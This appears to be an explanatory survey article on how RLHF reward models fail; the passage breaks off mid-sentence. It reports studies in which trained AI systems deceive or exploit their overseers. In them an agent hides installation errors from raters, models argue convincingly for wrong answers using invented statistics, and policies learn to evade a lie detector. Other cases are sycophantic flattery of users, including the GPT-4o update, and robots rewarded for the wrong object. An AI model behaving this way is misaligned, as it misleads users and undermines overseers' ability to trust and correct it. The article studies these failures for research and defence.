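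Borda's winner can still be a good choice. In this example, B might be the better compromise if the forty find A offensive and the sixty barely care. But developers should worry that nobody chose the rule and that its result depends on which answers happen to be in the data. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A beats B by 60 to 40. The policy would then learn to give A instead, although no rater had changed their mind.

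Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range suggests that raters disagree for reasons missing from the model's training data. Training can then favour answers whose scores are acceptable even at the low end of the range, which here would probably mean B. The researchers link hidden context to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its developers forbade, and present their method as a partial remedy. They don't establish when the predicted ranges are accurate.

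### When raters see only part of what happened

In one of OpenAI's 2017 experiments with RLHF, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object while raters watched through a camera. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, where it only seemed to be grasping the object. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

The reward model needn't have made any mistake here. If raters believe that the hand is holding the ball, a model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward the illusion, and additional comparisons from the same camera will confirm it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns in such cases. They assume that a rater sees observations instead of the full trajectory, forms a belief about what happened, and judges the trajectory by its expected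 reward under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, and observations that depend only on the state, RLHF learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(\tau))}\big[G(\tau')\big]$$

Here τ is the trajectory that occurred, O(τ) is what the rater saw of it, B is the rater's belief about which trajectories τ′ could have produced those observations, and G is the true total reward. The rater gives the same score to any two trajectories that produce the same observations, even if the trajectories are very different.

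A policy trained on this score can go wrong in two ways. In *deceptive inflation*, it looks better to raters than the truly best policy does, and they overestimate it by more. In *overjustification*, it gives up true reward to stop raters from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best to raters is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the best-looking policy must show at least one of these faults relative to the truly best one.

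The main example is a software assistant that installs a graphics driver and then, optionally, the CUDA package. The rater sees only a log file. Installing the driver earns 1 point, a successful CUDA installation earns another 10, and a failed one loses 5. The assistant can also install CUDA with a command that suppresses error messages. A failure hidden this way loses another point, though the size of this penalty is adjustable. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver, exactly as if the assistant had stopped after installing it.

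Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a rater who sees the short log thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure −5, so the rater values the short log at −2. The rater correctly values a visible failure at −4. Hiding the error therefore looks 2 points better than showing it, but is actually 1 point worse. The two right-hand columns below repeat the calculation for an installation that succeeds 10% of the time and a rater who is 90% sure that a short log means a hidden failure.

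| After installing the driver | True value, 50% success | Value to rater, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% success | Value to rater, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, show errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors even if the rater is moderately suspicious. With these numbers, the rater will prefer a log that hides errors to one that shows them, unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a short log means a hidden failure.

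The second rater is suspicious enough to deter the assistant from hiding errors, but stopping leaves the same short log as hiding them, so it looks bad too. The assistant therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, only to show in the log that it concealed nothing. This behavior, called overjustification, loses 3.5 points. Lang and colleagues show that when the chance of success is strictly between zero and one third, no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the right policy in this example.

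A developer who knew what raters believe could correct for those beliefs when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. The correction found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error messages were switched off. The developer can therefore infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the raters' choices, and a reward that greatly overvalues success with errors suppressed fits those choices perfectly.

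Outside such small examples, the correction would require a model of what each rater believes about everything they can't see. OpenAI's white lines took less work because they changed what raters saw.

### Do real raters fall for it?

Raters can have all the evidence and still lack the time to read it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF under these conditions makes a model better at persuading people without making it more accurate. Earlier studies of misleading models had mostly built in the deception through prompts, training data or deliberately bad rewards.

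The experiment used two tasks with known answers. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. In the second, from the programming benchmark APPS, a model wrote a Python program, and people had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests. The judges were 35 experienced readers hired online and 10 computing students, who earned more for correct verdicts. For each task they judged answers to 250 questions, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

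The researchers trained two reward models for the reading task, one on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements to do this for programming, so they gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This stood in for raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), but it was an automatic test rather than a learned reward.

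| Setting | Rise in share of answers judges approved (points) | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers judged correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Wen and colleagues report that true accuracy barely rose in any setting. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis that reproduces the result for the general reward, reports that accuracy fell by 1.8 points in that setting, compared with the 9.4-point rise in approval.

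The judges made these mistakes despite spending at least as much time on the model's work as they had before RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). Their comments suggested why they were misled. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and some contained invented statistics that judges found convincing. The incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, yet often passed every test the judges wrote. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Accuracy improved, and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

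Even the published numbers gave reasons for caution. Before any RLHF, the judges of the reading task were wrong more than 40% of the time, while guessing between two answers gives an error rate of 50%. Three minutes was therefore hardly enough to judge an answer.

In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found major bugs in the code for the training setup. The reward model never received the story that the questions were about, and the software had cut about 86–88% of the examples too short for anyone to answer from them. They fixed these problems in one of the experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims.

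These bugs could produce the reported result by themselves. A reward model without the story can't check answers against it, so it can score an argument only on how plausible it sounds. A policy without the relevant passage can hardly learn to answer better, but it can still learn to sound convincing. We can therefore learn little from the reading experiments about RLHF with a reward model that has the evidence. They look more like an accidental demonstration of the problem Lang and colleagues describe, with the reward model as the party lacking information. Chandna and colleagues say they don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

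Other work from 2025 supports that general claim, though none of it repeats Wen and colleagues' measurement of human error. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of its answers afterwards, 48% more than before. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language the researchers counted: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). These counts measure style and support, and an answer that contains weasel words can still be right.

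In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on the reactions of an audience simulated by language models. The models competed for this audience as sellers, election candidates and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The experiment shows that training on approval can favour falsehood when the audience can't check claims or doesn't try to. It can't show how often human raters would be deceived, because the audience included no people.

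### Help for raters

If raters approve bad answers because they miss the faults, one proposal is to have a model write critiques that point them out. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that such critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) tested critiques of computer code. For naturally occurring errors in model-written code, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the critic models also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject good code. People working with a critic model found about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

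Debate supplies the criticism by having someone argue the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposing answers to questions from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues later used. The judges couldn't read the passage. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, whereas Wen and colleagues reported the opposite for one-sided arguments. A plausible reason for the difference is that an opponent who has read the passage can point out an invented quotation.

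These results show how accurately people judge answers, but not what happens when a policy trains for a long time against the assisted judgements and learns which faults the critic or opponent tends to miss. Wen and colleagues criticised most tests of assistance for not using subtle, misleading errors, the kind such training would favour.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) added a lie detector to the labeling step of training, so that lies it caught would lose the approval they might otherwise have won. Their dataset, DolusChat, has 65,000 examples that pair a truthful answer with a deceptive one.

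The detector's overall accuracy may not be enough to deter lying, because a policy can learn which lies escape. Suppose a truthful answer scores 1, an undetected lie scores 2 and a detected lie scores −1. If the detector catches a share q of lies, a lie scores 2 − 3q on average, which is less than a truthful answer scores once q exceeds one third. A detector that catches 80% of lies is well above that threshold. But if the 20% that escape have something in common, a policy that finds the pattern can tell only lies of that kind and score higher than it would by telling the truth.

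Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector can produce either honest policies or policies that evade the detector. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates new answers throughout training, some policies learned to evade the detector and deceived in more than 85% of cases. GRPO produced honest policies when the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or when a strong KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Because DPO doesn't generate new answers during training, the policy has much less opportunity to discover a lie that the detector misses. The GRPO policies that did discover one became harder to catch than the original model.

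## Errors that reward models learn and agents exploit

A reward model can learn to reward the wrong features even when raters see everything and judge it well. Their choices show which sample was better but not why, so the model has to infer which features made the difference. Any feature that usually accompanies good behaviour helps it predict the choices, even if raters don't care about it. Researchers call reliance on such features *causal confusion*.

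In the video game CoinRun, the coin that the player must collect always lies to the right, and an agent can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin, as *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) notes. The reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal from it, so a perfect reward model would not have helped. In RLHF, the reward model can make the same mistake and then reward the agent for running right.

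### Features that only accompany good behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured the damage from reward model errors on three simulated robot tasks. To produce runs of widely varying quality, they replaced anywhere from none to all of an expert policy's actions with random ones. A program then compared the runs using each task's true reward. They trained a small neural network on 52,326 of these comparisons to learn a reward, then trained a new policy on that reward for a million steps.

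| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: bring the tip of an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding: bring food on a spoon to a patient's mouth | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching: scratch a spot on a patient's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On every task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did (277 against 124 on Feeding). Reinforcement learning was therefore not at fault, since it had found behaviour that the learned reward favoured.

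In most of the feeding runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Suppose the mouth is at position 0, a spoon 30 cm in front of it is at +30, and a spoon 20 cm behind it is at −20. The reward should fall as the spoon gets further from 0 in either direction. The learned reward instead rose steadily as the position number fell. Both rewards rank positions in front of the mouth in the same order, but the learned one gives a higher score to a spoon behind the patient's head than to a spoon in the mouth.

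The Reacher arm learned to fold up and spin. In the training runs, faster joint movement correlated with slightly higher reward, and the reward model learned this correlation. As an example with invented numbers, the model might give 1 point for reaching the target and 0.01 points per unit of speed. If speeds in the data differ by at most 10 units, those differences change the reward by at most 0.1 points and rarely affect which run scores higher. But an arm spinning at 500 units would earn 5 points without going near the target.

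The unseen comparisons could not expose either fault, because they came from the same mixture of expert and randomised runs as the training comparisons. Having 52,326 training comparisons also did not help much. That is exactly the number of pairs that 324 runs can form, so the behaviour in the data was probably much less varied than the count suggests.

Tien and colleagues then looked for what makes the problem worse. In Reacher, the true reward doesn't depend on joint angles and speeds, and removing them from the reward model's input improved the policy drastically. The same change didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. Errors in the preferences harmed the policy more than the test score. With two kinds of simulated rater error, accuracy was as high as with a perfect rater, or higher, but the policies were far worse.

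Hiding information from the reward model was especially harmful. When its inputs excluded the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth while spilling what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted inputs learned to feed the patient 99% of the time. The reward model needs information about the food to determine whether the patient ate, even though the robot may not need it to carry the food. The itch-scratching reward failed even with full information, no rater error, a bigger network and more data. It improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly recorded whether a scratch had occurred, which is close to what the model was supposed to learn.

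These are small networks with numerical inputs, and no person rated anything. But the central problem also applies to language models, where the input is text and nobody can list the irrelevant features and delete them.

### Length, formatting, apologies and goblins

Raters often prefer a longer answer because it contains more information, and a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Singhal and colleagues investigated the correlation between length and reward in 2023, and evaluators have since begun to correct for length. AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference system, reports both a raw win rate and one adjusted for length.

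*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two small language models trained with several reinforcement learning algorithms and a fixed reward model. With one algorithm, REINFORCE++, Qwen2.5-3B's answers became 47% longer. Its raw win rate rose by 10.6 percentage points, but its length-adjusted win rate rose by only 5.9. LLaMA3-8B's answers became 15% longer, and its gain shrank from 9.2 points to 6.4 after adjustment. Length therefore accounted for between 30% and 45% of the apparent improvement, though this estimate is uncertain because the extra words sometimes make an answer better. The gap between the raw and adjusted gains also reflects the bias of the benchmark's judge, which is separate from the bias of the reward model.

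Huang and colleagues also name markdown formatting, emojis and certain short phrases as patterns that policies exploit, but they don't measure these separately. In their one worked case, a reward model had come to give high scores to answers that contained an apology, and the policy apologised persistently until training collapsed. This may be because polite refusals, which usually include the word "sorry", often beat harmful answers in preference data, but that is a guess. We also can't tell from one case how common the fault is.

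A much better documented verbal habit is the tendency of OpenAI's models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how it began. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The pattern became easier to trace with GPT-5.4, because it was concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, a style that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in other responses.

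OpenAI compared outputs for the same training task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with these words. The designers presumably wanted playful metaphors, and the creatures happened to appear in them.

The habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, where the reward applied. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a loop in which some of the model's rewarded outputs became examples for later supervised training, which made the model more likely to use the words again. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data.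 GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI's coding tool needed an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from human comparisons, so this may not be a failure of RLHF in the strict sense. But it shows that removing a faulty reward may not remove the behaviour it reinforced if that behaviour is already in the next model's training data.

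### How agreement becomes sycophancy

*Sycophancy*, used here in the narrow sense of endorsing a user's false belief, can do real damage. Perez and colleagues had documented it in language models by 2022, and in 2023 Sharma and colleagues examined the preferences behind it. Raters may like an answer that agrees with the user because it is also warmer or more supportive. Sharma and colleagues found that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to win comparisons even after they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

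That finding concerns raters, and it leaves open how their bias reaches the trained policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, follow it through the reward model and then through optimisation. It helps to begin with the last step. For the objective with a KL penalty, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

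Each answer's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A smaller β weakens the penalty and so strengthens the optimisation.

Suppose the reference policy agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 1 point above every correction. The trained policy agrees 54% of the time with β = 1 and 76% of the time with β = 0.5. If the reward model favoured corrections by 1 point instead, agreement would fall to 14% at β = 1. The same reward for agreeing has little effect on a model that already corrects almost every mistake. If the reference policy agreed only 1% of the time, training with β = 1 would raise that to less than 3%.

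Average reward determines whether a behaviour becomes more or less common only when optimisation is weak. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99 out of 100 agreeing answers score 0 and the other, perhaps an unusually charming piece of flattery, scores 5. Agreement then averages 0.05, far below correction. At β = 1, a policy that initially agrees 30% of the time ends up agreeing 28% of the time. At β = 0.5, where optimisation is stronger, the rare high-scoring answer raises agreement to 93%. A developer who tested only β = 1 would have concluded that training reduces sycophancy.

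The reward model gets its preference for agreement from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues summarise the raters' bias on a prompt as

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}\right]$$

averaged over all such pairs. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, this quantity equals the average gap in learned reward between agreement and correction. Weak optimisation therefore increases sycophancy on a prompt when B is positive and reduces it when B is negative.

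B depends on the size of each win or loss as well as the number of wins. Suppose an agreeing answer is compared with ten corrections. It beats nine of them 60% of the time, but beats the tenth, which is superb, only 1% of the time. B is then about −0.09, because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. A few excellent corrections in the comparison data can therefore offset many weak preferences for agreement. The bias also differs from a political slant, because raters who reward agreement may favour whichever side the user takes, so a dataset balanced between the two sides can still teach sycophancy.

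To see how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rewards favoured the truth on most prompts, which is better than the word "amplifies" in the paper's title might suggest, but they still encouraged errors on a large share.

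Shapira and colleagues then tested the effect of selecting answers by reward. They used best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. They had measured the reward gap on another model's answers, so this was a fair test of whether the gap predicts the change. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the version before that training. The experiments support the link from reward to behaviour, but they provide much less evidence for the link from raters to reward, because the researchers did not measure B with human raters and relied on earlier work for the bias.

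Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from raising the rate of agreement above the reference policy's:

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agree}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{correct}]}\right\}$$

In the example where agreement always scores 1 point more, the penalty is 1 point, which cancels the advantage. In the example with rare flattery, the penalty is 1.7 points at β = 0.5, even though agreement scores lower on average. In both cases the policy would again agree 30% of the time, so the correction preserves any sycophancy the policy started with. The correction also needs a detector that recognises agreement with a false belief, whose mistakes the policy could learn to exploit. Shapira and colleagues have not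 trained a policy with the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a similar signal.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered this problem in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's explanation.

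ChatGPT's training combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed the handling of memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

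Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to favour an answer that agrees with it. If they are right, the new signal is risky, because ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up are judging replies to their own prompts, whereas ordinary raters judge replies to other people's. Nobody has tested the conjecture directly, and OpenAI published no figures separating the signal's effect from that of the other changes.

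Several checks failed to stop the update:

- OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and sycophancy was not on their list of things to test.

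OpenAI judged the A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward signal. A policy that had learned to win thumbs-up by agreeing with people would do well on such a test, just as Tien and colleagues' faulty rewards did well on comparisons from the same source as their training data. The expert testers provided the only evidence from a different source, and OpenAI overrode it, a decision it has since called wrong.

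After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before launch. These changes mainly affect the checks around training, and the company did not say whether it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

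### Robots rewarded for the wrong object

Users noticed the sycophantic update within days, but a learned reward can also teach a fault that improves the usual measure of success as it becomes more common. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found this in reward models that judge robots from camera images. One of these models, Robometer, receives the instruction and eight images of a run, and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded.

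The robot's main task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In simulation, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on Robometer's score. For comparison, they trained the same policy on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They counted a run as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot opened the upper drawer but not the middle one. They also ran the trained policies on a physical robot arm, with 120 trials for each row below.

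| Training reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, physical robot | Wrong drawer, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, re-rendered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

When trained with the reward model Robometer, the robot learned to open the wrong drawer about as quickly as it learned to open the right one. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same effect. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen only the improvement. On the physical robot, wrong-drawer failures differed by 14 points between Robometer and the simulator's record, but the size of that difference is uncertain (95% interval about 4 to 25).

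Robometer's overall accuracy hid how poorly it distinguished successes from runs that opened the wrong drawer. On the starting policy's runs, its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.85, where guessing would give 0.5. But in most of the failures the robot accomplished almost nothing, which made them easy to score low. Between successes and wrong-drawer failures, the AUROC was only 0.54. Wrong-drawer runs were about 17% of the failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. It had evidently learned what opening a drawer looks like without connecting the instruction to a particular drawer.

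The exponential formula from the analysis of sycophancy explains why both successes and wrong-drawer failures became more common. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all the policy's runs. On the starting policy, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. Robometer ranked success highest, but training mostly replaced runs that achieved nothing, and replacing them with wrong-drawer failures raised the score almost as much as replacing them with successes.

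Before training on a second task, Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict the results. The robot had to put a red cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, and when the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, it did so almost regardless of which cube was there. The researchers predicted trouble in one of three arrangements, with the decoy in the favoured position. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

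Developers can use this as a check. They run the starting policy, label the outcomes, score the runs with the reward model, and see whether wrong-object runs score above the runs they would replace. The check took only 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one round of training, and it was right in all nine of the researchers' main studies, seven of which they had predicted in advance. Optimising more gently is not an adequate fix, because wrong-drawer failures increased with every further step away from the starting policy.

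A successful repair changed the images that Robometer scored. After each simulated run, the researchers returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original position and produced the images again. A robot that had opened only the upper drawer then appeared to have done nothing. Success rose as much as with the simulator's record, and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed (last row of the table). The method needs a simulator that can reset objects, although the policy it produced also worked on the physical robot. It also needs an instruction that names the objects that may move, which "tidy the kitchen" doesn't. All of this evidence comes from two tasks.

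### What a reward model's test score predicts

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it picks the better answer on a fixed set of prompts and answers that somebody has already judged. Public benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 work the same way. Their scores measure how well the model recognises good answers in the benchmark, but developers want to know how good a policy will be after it has trained against the model.

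The test score does carry some information about that. Huang and colleagues propose a method called R2M, which feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and updates part of the reward model at every training step. Their results let us compare three reward models that differ in accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4, not people, judged the answers. They used each reward model to train the same two language models with the same algorithm, RLOO.

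| Reward model | Accuracy (Qwen / LLaMA runs) | Policy's length-adjusted win rate (Qwen / LLaMA) |
|---|---|---|
| R2M without updates | 68.3% / 69.2% | 15.8% / 24.4% |
| Ordinary fixed model | 72.3% / 72.3% | 21.9% / 28.4% |
| R2M with updates | 77.4% / 78.6% | 24.8% / 34.5% |

The more accurate model produced the better policy in both cases. However, these are variants of one reward model, and the last row gives its accuracy at the end of training, when it had already changed along with the policy. R2M also collects no new preference labels. It treats the answer the reward model scores highest as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. If the reward model already gives apologies higher scores, the apologetic answer will win, so it isn't obvious that R2M would fix the shortcut that Huang and colleagues use to motivate it.

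Other evidence points against relying on accuracy. Tien and colleagues found that reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models trained on less data, whose accuracy was 98.5%. According to Luo and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed that static ranking accuracy only imperfectly predicts behaviour after optimisation. In theory, too, low average error doesn't guarantee a good policy.

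Even a test that targets the right failure can be a poor predictor of how much that failure will increase. In a set of smaller drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues tried to predict how much wrong-drawer failures would increase under Robometer. How well Robometer separated those failures from successes had a correlation of only 0.10 with the increase. The gap between the failures' average score and the average for all the policy's runs had a correlation of 0.80. This second measure depends on the starting policy as well as the reward model, so a public benchmark can't provide a single value that holds for every policy. A reward model may be safe for a policy that rarely opens the wrong drawer or agrees with a mistake, and harmful for one that often does.

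These tests also require someone to name the failure first. Shapira and colleagues could measure the reward for agreement because they were looking for sycophancy, and Luo and colleagues had defined a wrong drawer before they scored any runs. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025 but still had no launch test for it. Probably no one had written a test for a failure as hard to foresee as the goblins.

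## Why a reward model that is accurate on average can still produce a bad policy

Training moves a policy towards the highest scores, so a single wrong score that is high enough can determine what the policy learns, even if the reward model's average error is low.

Suppose a policy can give 1,000 possible answers to a prompt and initially gives each one equally often. 99 of the answers are worth 1 and the other 901 are worth 0. The reward model scores every answer correctly except one worthless answer, which it scores 2. Its average error is 2/1,000, or 0.002. The policy that maximises the learned reward gives that one answer every time. It earns 0 where the best policy would earn 1, so its regret is 1, the largest possible. Training made the policy worse, because the untrained policy earned 0.099 on average.

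Ordinary tests would probably miss the fault. Given one good and one worthless answer, the reward model picks the good one 99.9% of the time. A developer who checked 100 randomly drawn answers would miss the faulty one nine times out of ten. The learned reward also has a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward over the starting policy's answers. *Correlated Proxies* defines a proxy by this kind of correlation, and a proxy that meets the definition can still be hackable.

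### How small the average error has to be

A low enough average error does rule the problem out. A worthless answer beats good answers that the model correctly scores at 1 only if the model scores it above 1, which is an error of more than 1. That error on one answer in 1,000 adds more than 0.001 to the average. So if the average error is below 0.001, the policy that maximises the learned reward gives a good answer.

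The same reasoning works in general. A policy that maximises the learned reward goes wrong only if the model overrates the answer it chose or underrates the best one, so its regret is at most the sum of those two errors. If the test data include every answer with a probability of at least m, and the average error is ε, then

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{m}$$

But m is usually tiny. With 1,000 equally likely answers it is 0.001, and with a million it is 0.000001. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ answers of only 20 tokens. A developer could not measure an error small enough to give a useful guarantee over all of them.

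Fluri and colleagues call this failure an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. They also prove that for any fixed error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can achieve that error and still lead to a policy with high regret. So a developer can't rely on one error threshold for every data distribution.

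They also show that similar problems persist when training penalises the policy for moving away from its reference policy. This can happen because overrating an answer that the reference policy gives with probability p adds only p times the error to the average, while the KL penalty for always giving that answer is β log(1/p). For example, if β = 1 and the reference policy gives a worthless answer once in a million times, the penalty for always giving it is about 14. If the reward model scores that answer 20 and every other answer at most 1, the best policy under the penalised objective gives it more than 99% of the time, although the average error is only 0.00002. The penalty works much better when errors are small. At β = 1, it would keep the probability of the faulty answer among the 1,000 below 1%.

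### Proxies that no optimisation can turn bad

An unhackable proxy, as Skalse and colleagues define it, is safe however hard a policy optimises for it. Formally, let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under the proxy and the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

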